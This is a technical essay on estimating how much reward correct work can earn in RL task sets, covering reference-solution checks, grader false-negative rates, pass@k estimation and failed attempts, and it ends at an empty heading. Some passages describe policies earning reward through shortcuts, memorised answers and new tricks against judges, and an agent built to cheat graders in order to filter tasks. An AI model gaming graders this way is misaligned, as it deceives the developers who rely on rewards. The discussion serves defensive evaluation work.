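Suppose that the reference passes with probability q on each independent run. It then passes five times in a row with probability q⁵. The 95% lower confidence bound is the value of q at which five straight passes would happen only 5% of the time:

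q⁵ = 0.05, so q = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

Five passes therefore put the pass rate above about 55%. The three validation trials that Reflection AI ran on its feature-removal tasks put it above only 37%. Raising this lower bound above 90% takes 29 straight passes, and raising it above 95% takes 59. An item whose reference solution passes 90% of the time gets through a five-run filter 59% of the time.

The average pass rate over a whole set is much easier to estimate. The developer can run every surviving reference once more and take the share that pass. The original five runs can't be used for this, because the filter kept only items that passed all of them. If 990 of 1,000 survivors pass the sixth run, the estimated average pass rate is 0.990 with a standard error of about 0.003, though the developer still knows little about any one item.

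### What a pass or a failure means

| Reference | Empty run | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes | Always scores zero | The grader accepts at least one solution and rejects doing nothing |
| Always passes | Passes | The reference's pass is not evidence, unless inaction is correct |
| Always fails | Always scores zero | There is a fault in the reference, the environment, the submission path or the grader |
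| Sometimes passes | Always scores zero | The environment or grader is unstable, or the reference itself is |

Correct work may still earn reward on an item whose reference solution fails. For example, the reference may depend on a web page that has since changed, while a newly written solution would pass, so cᵢ, the expected reward of correct work on the item, could still be 1. A few more runs help locate the fault. If the reference passes with more memory, the memory limit is the likely cause. If it passes when graded in its original sandbox, the likely cause is the submission path. If neither change helps, someone has to read the logs.

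Reference solutions seem to fail rarely in curated public task sets. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) dropped only one of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks because its reference repair was unusable. Of 20 tasks sampled from R2E-Gym, another coding collection, 19 completed setup, and the reference earned full reward on all 19. Failures could be far more common in a newly generated set.

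A passing reference shows that the grader accepts one particular solution, often one written before the tests. This is evidence about the maximum reward achievable by any means, since anyone who copied the reference would also pass. It is weaker evidence about the ceiling, because the ideal solver has only the instructions and the environment to work from. For example, the repair that contains the function name get_annotation passes its tests every time because its author chose the name, but that name is hidden from the solver.

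The test is weaker still for mathematics items, where the reference is often only a final answer. Submitting the answer key to the grader compares the key with itself, so a wrong key also passes. The run can still detect a key that the grader cannot parse. Reflection AI dropped mathematics questions whose reference answer its software could not convert into a mathematical object, because the grader would otherwise have compared answers as text, which rejects many correct answers.

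Reflection AI calls reference checks "necessary but not sufficient" for judging a task's health, because the reference scripts do not always follow the paths an agent may find and can hide basic problems in the agent's environment. It therefore also tested tasks with attempts by live models. "Necessary" is fair as a rule for deciding which tasks to keep, but slightly too strong as a claim about the reward ceiling, since a task with an outdated reference may still reward all correct work.

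A grader that passes the reference solution may still reject many other correct solutions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used a panel of language models to look for tests that demand more than the instructions specify. The panel flagged 117 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks (35%). It rated 39 and 115 of these, respectively, as significant rather than mild. These are model judgements, and chance-corrected agreement between the judges was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect. The flagged share doesn't measure the loss of reward, because some correct solutions will happen to satisfy an overly strict test. Still, the tests for many of these tasks probably reject some correct solutions even though the references pass.

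### Trying other correct solutions

The remedy is to submit correct solutions that differ from the reference. Competitive programming has many of these because contest sites keep past entrants' programs. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected up to eight human-written programs per problem and ran them all on the same test inputs. They trusted the outputs when two programs agreed on more than 90% of the inputs, and kept only the inputs with matching outputs. This removes many tests with a wrong expected answer. They also needed a special comparison program for 25.4% of their problems because more than one output was right, for instance when the order of a list did not matter. A grader that compared text exactly could reject correct programs on those problems while still accepting the reference.

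Most software repositories contain only one repair for each bug, so someone has to write the alternatives. The writer should see only what the policy sees, because anyone who has read the reference is likely to copy its unstated choices. Reflection AI used an AI agent to find places where the instructions and surrounding code allowed several reasonable implementations but the tests accepted only some of them. Where practical, the agent confirmed the problem by writing and running a reasonable implementation that the tests rejected. Separately, language models checked whether a solver could determine every tested requirement from the visible material. Reflection AI withheld the reference from these models to avoid biasing the result.

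A rejected alternative lowers the estimate of cᵢ only if the alternative is correct, and checking that may require expert judgement. *Where the Verifier Fails* avoids this difficulty by rewriting a known correct answer without changing its meaning. Any rejection of the rewritten answer is then certainly a false negative, so no human or stronger model has to judge it. But the method only detects errors about the form of an answer, so it cannot show whether a grader would reject a different approach to the problem.

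Yin and colleagues used both kinds of variation to study graders written by AI models. They gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks, withheld the reference solutions, and asked each model to write graders. They tested the graders on 1,566 correct submissions and 3,427 incorrect ones. The correct submissions were 222 reference solutions, 840 cosmetic variants, and 504 solutions that used a different implementation or route. Depending on the model, the graders accepted 21–70% of the correct submissions and rejected 79–96% of the incorrect ones.

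Most false rejections came from graders that rejected everything, which accounted for 88–96% of rejections of correct work in the detailed records of nine models. Running a single reference solution through such a grader would have exposed the problem. The remaining errors are harder to find. In one case, a model's grader for a repair to the plotting library Matplotlib wrongly forbade changes to one part of the library. The model had tested the grader only on repairs to permitted locations, so every check came out as expected, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the error.

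The models that wrote the graders had no reference solution to check against, so a careful developer would probably get better rates. The rates still show that running the reference solution catches graders that reject everything, while running varied solutions catches graders that accept only what their author had in mind.

### Measured false-negative rates

A developer who cannot test several solutions on every item can use published measurements to estimate roughly how much correct work a type of grader rejects. Rule-based mathematics checkers convert an answer into a standard form and compare it with the answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers accept, on average, 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% on general science questions. He et al. compared the verdicts of test suites for programming problems with the official verdicts from contest sites.

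| Grader | Correct submissions accepted | How the researchers determined correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests from the TACO collection | 75–81% | Official contest verdicts |
| Tests from CodeContests | 86–90% | Official contest verdicts |
| HardTests, the new suite by He and colleagues | 92–96% | Official contest verdicts |
| Rule-based checker in *StudyBench* (2026) | 30% | A second check by a language model |

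The last figure comes from the checker's verdicts on 6,720 answers by Qwen3-8B. The rules accepted 739 answers and a language model judged another 1,753 correct, so the rules accepted 739 of 2,492 correct answers. This assumes that the rules accepted no wrong answers and the language model was right about the rest. If the language model accepted wrong answers, the true figure is higher. *StudyBench* nevertheless recommends using the rules alone as a training reward because they so rarely accept a wrong answer. That choice guards against false rewards but keeps the reward ceiling low, at least until the policy learns which forms of answer the rules accept.

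The widely quoted figure of 38.5% from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the share of rejected answers that were correct. The reward ceiling depends on the share of correct answers that were rejected (the false-negative rate), which is much smaller. In the study, a model answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, giving about a million answers. A standard rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of the properly formatted answers, and two language models agreed that 87,000 of these were correct. A manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found only one mistake. If nearly all the other answers were accepted and correct, the false-negative rate was about 87,000 in 861,000, or 10%. It would be somewhat higher if many of the others failed the format check. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar rate, 10.4%, for a rule-based checker on MATH-500.

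False negatives also distort the histogram of success rates. Xu and colleagues compared the checker's rewards with the verdicts of language models during training on 5,000 hard problems. In one example from early in training, the checker found no correct attempt on 50% of the problems, and the language models found none on 35%. So on 15% of the problems, the policy had found a solution at least once but received no reward. It is worth marking an item's failed attempts again with a different grader before treating the item as too hard.

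The measured acceptance rate for correct solutions also depends on who wrote them. On problems of the third difficulty level, HardTests accepted 75% of a small Qwen model's correct programs and 93% of GPT-4o's, using the same tests. The ideal solver is probably more like the stronger model, so correct solutions by strong models or skilled people are a better sample for estimating the ceiling.

The sample should also cover many items rather than many attempts per item. Gupta and Joshi report that grader failures are correlated within a group of eight attempts at one problem, with a coefficient of 0.53, though shared difficulty may explain part of this. At that level of correlation, eight attempts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones:

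8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

When acceptance rates are averaged over items, the ceiling is their average weighted by each subject's share of the set. If 60% of a set is mathematics, where the grader accepts 90% of correct answers, and 40% is programming, where it accepts 95%, these rates give a ceiling of 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.92.

### New tests that fail the reference

Developers often respond to weak tests by adding stronger ones, but every added test could reject correct work. Rajan studied this in June 2026 on 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks that an audit had marked for repair. One language model wrote additional tests to block known wrong solutions, and another model-based check assessed whether each test would block them. By that check, 10 of the 11 tasks were repaired.

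Rajan then ran the tests from eight of the approved pairs of test and wrong solution. Only one worked as intended. Six failed on the reference repair itself, and the last could not run for a technical reason. One of the six expected a function called escape to turn HTML codes into ordinary characters, the reverse of what it is meant to do. Another crashed because it passed the same argument twice. Two more checked for the wrong behavior, one imported a class incorrectly, and one set up a database case in which the repaired line never ran. The judging model had read the tests and correctly identified what they were meant to check, but it did not detect that they were broken.

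Rajan added a step that ran each new test against the reference solution before the judging model saw it. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Discarding these from the original batch cut the number of repaired tasks from 10 to 3. When the system could write replacements for the failed tests, the number rose to 9.

If such a test had gone into a training set, a correct solution could not have earned the reward on that item. The rate may differ in other sets, since the 105 tests came from only 11 tasks in two projects and tests for the same task are likely to share mistakes. Even a much lower rate would justify rerunning the reference solution after every change to a grader.

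Rerunning the reference solution does not catch added tests that fit it too closely. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A manual inspection found that 53 of the new suites (10.6%) checked for behaviour specific to the reference repair. The reference passes such tests, and only a different correct repair can expose the problem by failing them. The researchers corrected the 53 suites before reporting their results.

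### Limits on memory and time

A reference solution that passes on a developer's powerful machine may fail in training. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each sandbox exactly the recommended resources and shut it down as soon as it exceeded them, while the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

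| Setting | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit at the recommended resources | 5.8% | – |
| Limit at three times the recommended resources | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Almost 4 of the 6 points came from raising the limit beyond three times the recommended resources. Up to that level, fewer sandboxes crashed, but chance could explain the differences in success rates, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond it, the model could use methods that needed more resources. On a task about fitting a statistical network, some models started by installing many data-science packages, which under tight limits used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Other models implemented the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library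 and needed far less memory.

The 6 points are a change in one model's score, so the ceiling may not have changed by the same amount. A memory limit, like a time or token limit, lowers the ceiling only if no correct solution fits within it, and the statistical task has one that fits.

Random crashes can lower the reward ceiling without noticeably changing a model's score. A weak policy loses little when a crash ends an attempt that was going to fail anyway, but an ideal solver loses the whole reward. If crashes hit correct work at the 5.8% rate of the strictest setting, they would lower the ceiling by almost 0.06, even though Anthropic saw no clear change in the model's success rate when most of them disappeared. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since an ideal solver would use memory sparingly.

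Running each reference under both the training limits and much looser ones separates these cases. If a reference passes only under the looser limits, the item needs either a leaner solution or more resources. If it fails occasionally under the training limits but never under the looser ones, the likely cause is crashes from brief peaks in memory use. Recording how much memory and time the reference uses also helps, because a reference script goes straight to the answer, while a solver who starts from the instructions has to explore, install tools and run tests within the same limits. If the reference alone takes 90% of the allowed time, its pass is weak evidence that a solver could find and finish a solution in time.

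Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed resources and the shutdown limit separately, so that a brief spike in resource use does not end an attempt. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests setting the shutdown limit at three times the recommended level. The best setting varies by task set. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, providing five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. A ceiling measured under one setting therefore applies only to that setting.

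System load may also affect whether reference solutions pass. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though it did not measure the effect formally. Solutions that pass on a lightly loaded system may fail more often when thousands of sandboxes run at once, so a developer should rerun a sample of them during training, under the same load as the policy's attempts.

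## Repeated attempts by stronger models

Running a reference solution tests whether the grader accepts work by someone who already knew the answer. A model attempting the task has only the instructions and the environment, as the policy does. If it succeeds without cheating, that shows a solver can produce an accepted solution from those materials alone, which running the reference can't show. Failure is harder to interpret, even after many attempts by a strong model.

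### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each item and count the items with at least one success. The result is noisy because each item contributes only a 0 or 1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave a better estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model.

Make n attempts at an item, where n is at least k, and let c be the number of successes. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n attempts. A choice contains no success only if all k attempts come from the n − c failures, which can happen in C(n − c, k) ways. The share of choices with at least one success is the estimate:

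pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With ten attempts, one success and k = 5, this is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true pass@k. Any k of the n attempts are independent, so every subset of k attempts has probability pass@k of containing a success. Averaging over all these subsets keeps the same expected value and reduces the noise. Putting the observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, underestimates pass@k on average, and gives 0.41 in the example. The bias arises because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so random errors in p raise the average estimate of the chance that all k attempts fail.

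The formula works only up to k = n. It also returns zero for every k when c is zero, even if the true success rate is 5%. Over a whole set, overestimates from lucky results on other items offset these zeros, so the average is accurate. But an estimate of zero for a single item doesn't mean the item is impossible.

### What zero successes imply

One valid success proves that an item can be solved, where "valid" means that the attempt did the work correctly, without a shortcut or a memorised answer. But the ceiling depends on cᵢ, the expected reward of correct work, and one success shows only that cᵢ is above zero. For example, if a test accepts a third of all correct solutions, a perfect solver would pass at least once in 16 attempts 99.8% of the time, yet the item would contribute only a third of its weight to the ceiling.

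Zero successes prove nothing so definite. If a model passes an item with probability p on each attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper bound on the success rate is about 17% after 16 failures, 3% after 100, and 0.3% after 1,024. The bound applies only to the model tested, under the limits used in the test.

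The probability that the item is broken also depends on how common broken items are and on how often sound items have very low success rates. Suppose that 15% of a set is broken and never gives a reward, 10% is sound but the model passes it only 1% of the time, and the other 75% is so easy that the model always succeeds within a few attempts. By Bayes' rule, an item with no success in k attempts is broken with probability

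0.15 / (0.15 + 0.10 × 0.99^k)

This is 0.64 after 16 attempts and 0.80 after 100. So after 100 straight failures, one unsolved item in five is still sound.

If all the sound items accept correct work every time, the ceiling of this set is 0.85. The share of items with at least one success is 0.76 after 16 attempts and 0.81 after 100. This share approaches the ceiling from below, so a developer who used it as the ceiling would attribute the model's remaining failures to the task set.

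### Success rates close to zero

The answer depends heavily on the success rates of the hard items. In every row of the table, 15% of the set is broken and 10% is hard but sound, and only those success rates vary.

| Attempts without success | Hard items all at 1% | Hard items all at 0.1% | Half at 1.9%, half at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 300 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
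| 1,000 | above 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

*Probability that an unsolved item is broken.*

The first and last columns have the same average success rate, 1%, but 300 failures are strong evidence in one and fairly weak evidence in the other. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 250 attempts if the hard items all have a 1% success rate, and about 2,500 if they all have a 0.1% success rate.

Real task sets often resemble the last column. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of problems solved at least once kept rising over thousands of attempts, often roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the overall curve is this slow even though the chance of repeated failure on any one problem shrinks exponentially. When many problems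 have success rates very close to zero, each further round of attempts solves only a few more of them.

The gain from additional attempts differs between task sets. Cheng and colleagues made 1,024 attempts at each problem in six test sets. The base version of Qwen3-14B solved 75.9% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts and 90.0% within 1,024, so the last 768 attempts solved more than half of the problems that remained. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the share solved rose from 57.9% to 63.1%, so the same number of additional attempts solved only about an eighth of the remaining problems.

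A developer can roughly estimate the tail by counting the items that a model solved exactly once. Dividing that count by the number of attempts per item gives about the number of new items that one more attempt at every item should solve. This follows the reasoning behind the Good–Turing method for estimating unseen species. In a set of 1,000 items where the model solves each hard item on 1% of attempts, about 37 items would have exactly one success after 100 attempts. Another 100 attempts at every item should then solve at most about 37 more.

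But the count misses items with success rates far below one in n. If the hard items had a 0.1% success rate, only about nine would have exactly one success. From that count, one would correctly predict that few more would be solved in the next 100 attempts, but about 90 sound items would still be unsolved.

Restricting extra attempts to unsolved items reduces the total number needed. In the example with a 1% success rate on hard items, making 16 attempts at all 1,000 items and 84 more at the roughly 235 with no success takes about 36,000 attempts instead of 100,000. The developer should calculate pass@k from only the first 16 attempts at each item, because stopping at a success makes the observed success rate too high.

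### Three uses of an all-fail result

Developers disagree about what to do with an item that a strong model never solves. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) says that, with frontier models, a 0% pass rate over many attempts, such as 0% pass@100, most often means that the task is broken, and it recommends rechecking the instructions and graders. In one of its examples, a Terminal-Bench task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked for it at one particular path.

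Anthropic gives no count to support "most often", and the claim can't hold for every set. It fits the example above, where 80% of the items unsolved after 100 attempts were broken. But if only 5% of a set is broken and another 20% is sound with a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, only 22% of the unsolved items are broken. The advice therefore suits ordinary tasks and recent models better than a carefully checked set designed to be extremely hard.

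In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) automatically discarded tasks that OpenAI's o3 model failed in all 16 attempts. A language model had written the command-line tasks, their environments and their tests without human help. The o3 filter removed about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks. The pipeline checked that the final tests failed in the starting state, but it relied on o3's successes as evidence that they could pass.

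This rule probably discarded few sound tasks that o3 could solve. Of the tasks that survived, o3 solved about half on all 16 attempts, which leaves roughly 1,600 with between 1 and 15 successes. If those were spread evenly, each count would hold about 110 tasks, and a similar number of sound tasks would have had no successes by bad luck. The rule discarded about 3,000 tasks, so most of them were either faulty or far beyond o3. Faults seem likelier, since the tasks covered routine matters such as log analysis and file operations. This conclusion would be weaker if many sound tasks had success rates close to zero.

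Reflection AI also discarded terminal tasks that a strong model failed on all k attempts. It defends this rule as practical, but states that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible or badly specified. For software tasks, it used language models to judge whether the attempts in a group all failed because of real difficulty, missing requirements, a broken environment or a grading failure. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used o3's inconsistent performance to select items for human review.

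These rules conflict less once their purposes are clear. A developer building a training set can tolerate discarding some sound items, even though some learning is lost, but one estimating the ceiling of an existing set cannot treat every discarded item as broken. In the example with hard items at 1%, a filter of 100 attempts would remove 187 of the 1,000 items, including 37 sound ones. The surviving set would have a ceiling of 1, while the original set has a ceiling of 0.85, so the developer has to specify which set an estimate describes.

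There is also some direct evidence that strong models fail on sound items. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier version of the POPE paper, drew training problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics with human-written solutions. Even strong proprietary models failed on many of these problems. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the help of partial solutions nevertheless improved on this training set when tested without them. The gains may have come mostly from the easier problems, so this result does not show how often a strong model's failure is misleading.

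### The policy's own pass@k as a ceiling

Another candidate for the ceiling is the policy's own pass@k before training. If reinforcement learning only makes a policy more reliable at solutions it can already produce, the policy's average reward can't rise above the share of items it can already solve at all. The best-known support for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found that trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt, but that the base models often solved more problems when each had hundreds of attempts.

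Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, reached a similar conclusion after training three small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. They took 64 samples per problem at a range of temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) and compared each model's best pass@64 before and after training. Using the best temperature matters because training made the models much less sensitive to temperature, so a comparison at one fixed temperature could favour either the trained or the untrained model.

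Training did not significantly increase the number of test problems solved. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, success rates on the training problems rose most, by about 45 percentage points, where they started at around 40%. Only two previously unsolved training problems became solvable, and no test problems did. Qin and colleagues call this limit a "coverage wall" and define it as pass@k as k goes to infinity. Sixty-four attempts are too few to measure it reliably, since a problem with a 1% success rate would go unsolved 53% of the time.

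Cheng and colleagues measured pass@1024 before and after each of their two training runs on the Qwen3-14B base model, and their results contradict the general claim.

| Test set | Before training | After mathematics | After mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet (planning) | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| MATH-500 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
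| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 100.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

Single-attempt accuracy rose on all six sets after both kinds of training, so it did not predict which way pass@1024 would move. BoxNet is the clearest counterexample to the proposed ceiling. Taking 34% as the share of solvable problems would have excluded problems, amounting to about a third of the set, that a later version of the same model could solve.

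Several of the other changes are small. Cheng and colleagues made exactly 1,024 attempts, so each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the fall from 90.0% to 83.3% is two problems. The fall on MATH-500 after mathematics training is six problems out of 500.

Guessing also inflates the figures. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so a model choosing at random would get a given question right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. The base model's pass@16 was 91%, below random guessing, and its perfect score at 1,024 attempts is no evidence of scientific skill. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program choosing at random would get a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Part of the base model's late rise on AIME could therefore be luck, and a trained model that gives the same wrong answer every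 time loses this advantage without losing any ability.

### Whether training extends what a model can solve

*ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues find their results broadly consistent with this, since the large gains in pass@k tend to appear where the base model initially solved few problems.

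They attribute both outcomes to a shift between strategies. Across 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question in up to 16 attempts, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one coding problem, the task is to find the positions where one pattern appears close to another. The base model compared the positions pair by pair in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16. The base model may still occasionally use a strategy that is absent from 16 samples, so this doesn't prove that the trained model has a new ability.

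Cheng and colleagues also prove that a change in strategy preferences can move pass@k in either direction. Their result assumes that the model carries out every valid strategy perfectly. Take 1,024 attempts:

- Suppose that training removes every valid strategy on at least 10% of items, and that at most 2.5% of items had initial success rates below 0.36%. Pass@1024 then falls by more than 5 percentage points.
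- Suppose instead that at least 10% of items had initial success rates below 0.024%, and that training leaves at most 2.5% of items below 0.36%. Pass@1024 then rises by more than 2.5 points.

Neither case needs a new strategy. The rise comes from solutions that the base model could in principle produce but almost never did.

This suggests that much of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Consider a task of ten steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. The model completes the whole task about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time. Yue and colleagues could fairly call this greater reliability at things the model already knew, and Liu and colleagues the solving of a new problem. A ceiling estimate based on any practical number of attempts by the untrained model would have missed this rise in reward, from almost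 zero to 0.35 on a sound task.

Training can also start from zero observed successes if the model later succeeds by chance. In *POPE*, a model trained on a single hard problem often earned no reward for a while, then solved it once and learned it quickly. Training on other tasks can have the same effect, as in the earlier example of Gemma-3-12B-IT and the planning problem. Qin and colleagues found that, in an artificial task where a model finds its way through a tree of steps, training got past the coverage wall when the model could explore new actions and apply them to problems with a similar structure.

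Easier items in a set can stall progress on hard ones. In one experiment, POPE mixed 256 hard problems with 256 easier ones. The share of hard problems solved within 32 attempts rose faster at first than in training on the hard problems alone, but it levelled off lower. POPE attributes this to ray interference, a tendency of training to keep improving the policy where it already earns reward, at the expense of everything else. In a typical run from the earlier version, the share of problems that the policy failed on all 16 attempts fell at first and then rose again. After about 150 steps, the policy could no longer solve some problems that the base model could.

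The developer should therefore keep successes from the whole run. If the policy solved an item validly at step 50 and never again, the item is still solvable, and the later zeros are the policy's failures. Pooling valid successes from the base model, every saved version of the policy and any stronger models gives the longest list of items known to be solvable.

### Hints from a partial solution

When no model solves an item, giving a model part of the reference solution can help show why. The earlier version of POPE describes a procedure for this, starting with problems that Qwen3-4B failed on all 32 attempts. The researchers obtained a solution to each problem from a person or from the stronger model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and divided it at natural breaks, such as the end of a step in a derivation. They then gave Qwen3-4B longer and longer opening portions of the solution to find the shortest one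 that let it succeed in at least 30% of 16 attempts.

If the model succeeds when given a short opening to the solution, the grader accepts the right answer and the model can finish the solution. The model had trouble only with starting, so the task probably isn't broken. Thirty-two failures without the opening put the unaided success rate below about 9%, so a 30% success rate with it is unlikely to be luck. Trying many openings makes a lucky result more likely, but a fresh batch of attempts with the chosen opening would remove that doubt.

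The length of the hint matters, as it did in Zhu and Han's experiment. The model still has to derive the answer if the hint only sets up the problem, but a hint that stops one line before the answer mostly tests whether the grader can read the answer.

Hints can also make a broken item look sound. If an error in the reference solution produced a wrong answer key, a model shown the solution's opening may reach the same wrong answer and earn the reward. In coding, the opening may reveal an unstated requirement, such as the function name get_annotation in the SWE-bench Verified item. Success then shows that the item is solvable with information an ordinary solver doesn't have, so it is evidence about the maximum by any means. Success with a hint is evidence about the ceiling only if the hint contains nothing beyond what a competent solver could work out from the instructions and environment.

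The result is strongest when a model trained with hints then solves the problem without them. POPE trains on a mix of the original problems and versions that include the opening of a solution. Its trained model solved 10% more of the hard training problems than standard reinforcement learning did, measured by pass@16 without hints. Solving a problem without the hint removes most of the doubt about leaked information, unless the model memorised the answer during training.

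For some of the problems, the small model failed no matter which opening of the reference solution it was given as a hint. These failures are hard to interpret because the reference may have been wrong, or the model may have been unable to follow it even when most of the work was done.

### False successes

More attempts make it less likely that a sound item goes unsolved, but they also make it more likely that some attempt passes by a shortcut. Suppose each attempt at a broken item has a 1% chance of passing through a weak check or a lucky guess. The chance that at least one attempt passes is then 63% after 100 attempts and nearly 100% after 1,000. As k grows, pass@k therefore counts every item that can be passed by any means, including those on which correct work earns no reward.

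The remedy is to inspect the successes, which can take little work, since an item with one success in 100 attempts has only one to inspect. Such rare passes deserve the most suspicion. Reflection AI had a language model check successful attempts at terminal tasks for cheating and for problems with the environment, such as missing tools. During training, its judge saw only the final patch for software tasks, and the company updated the judging criteria as the policy began using new tricks, so passes from early in a run may include tricks that the criteria didn't yet cover. Those passes are worth judging again with the latest criteria.

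Reflection AI also built an agent that used a list of known tricks to try to earn full reward for wrong or unfinished work, and removed every task on which the agent succeeded. A developer estimating the ceiling could use the same agent but keep every task. If the agent can cheat on a task, a success from an ordinary attempt at that task needs closer inspection before it counts as proof that honest work can pass.

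Contamination is harder to detect because a memorised solution can look like one the model worked out. Developers can search their own training data for copies of the items, but usually cannot search another company's. GPT-5.2 solved SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which shows how memorisation can make a strong model's successes misleading. Newly written items are less likely to be contaminated, which is an advantage of generated sets such as Endless Terminals.

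It also helps to ask the model for an answer without letting it reason first. Reflection AI counted a correct answer obtained this way as a fault in the task. If a problem should need a page of work, an immediate correct answer suggests that the model memorized the answer, the question leaks it, or it is easy to guess.

### Misleading failures

Repeated attempts by one model share its habits and gaps in knowledge, so a hundred failures may all come from the same mistake. Suppose one of four models solves an item 10% of the time and the other three never do. A developer who picks one model at random and makes 100 attempts has a 25% chance of seeing a success. Making 25 attempts with each of the four raises this to 93%.

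Varying a single model's temperature can help. Qin and colleagues found that, before training, higher temperatures slightly improved success on hard problems but reduced it on easy ones. They also found that one small model's success on a mathematics problem depended on whether it happened to write "unit" or "block", although the choice made no mathematical difference. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning might therefore also reveal a success that repeated sampling missed.

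All models also share the software that connects them to the environment. In Endless Terminals, that software allowed only non-interactive commands, so no model could use interactive programs such as the text editor vim. If a task required one, adding more models would not help.

Short limits can also make easy items look hard. POPE allowed attempts of up to 32,000 tokens when identifying hard problems, because a tighter limit cuts off long but correct reasoning. It found that problems that were hard only because of truncation usually posed little difficulty in training, since models learned to shorten their reasoning. A developer should therefore run the stronger model under both the training limits and looser ones. Success only under the looser limits suggests that the instructions and grader are sound, but it doesn't show whether a more economical solution would fit the training limits,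 which the ceiling depends on.

Some training systems discard slow attempts. Reflection AI, for example, dropped attempts that ran past a deadline and kept a group only if enough of its attempts had finished. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour. If correct solutions to an item tend to be slow, a success rate based only on finished attempts will be too low, so the developer needs to record how many attempts ran out of time.

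Reading the failed attempts often reveals causes like these. Gandhi and colleagues examined the 77 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that their best small model never solved. The model got stuck repeating the same commands on 30 of them and ran out of turns on 20, with both problems on 11. On the other 38, it stopped early with a wrong solution, often in specialised fields such as cryptanalysis. These patterns point to the model's weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model with more turns and better supporting software, solved 42.8% of the whole benchmark.

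A stronger model can also fail because its solution is better than the one the grader expects. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. If every attempt by a strong model produces the same unexpected but defensible solution, the developer should suspect the grader, even if weaker models regularly pass the task.

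## Human review of sampled items

Repeated failures suggest that an item may be faulty, but someone still has to check. A reviewer can read the instructions, tests and reference solution and judge whether the grader would accept correct work. A test-taker can also try to solve the item, seeing only what the policy sees.

A test-taker's honest success shows that an item can be solved, but a failure proves little, as with a model. A reviewer can show why correct work fails, which failed attempts alone can't show, however many there are. However, the reviewer may misjudge what a good solver would work out from the surrounding code.

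On short tasks, a blind attempt may take less time than carefully judging whether the item is fair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of SWE-Bench Pro by Scale AI and Reflection AI, reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours settling claims of faults in 200 items, or about two hours per item. By comparison, developers in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) estimated that an experienced engineer could finish 77.8% of the original SWE-bench repairs in under an hour.

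### Designing the review

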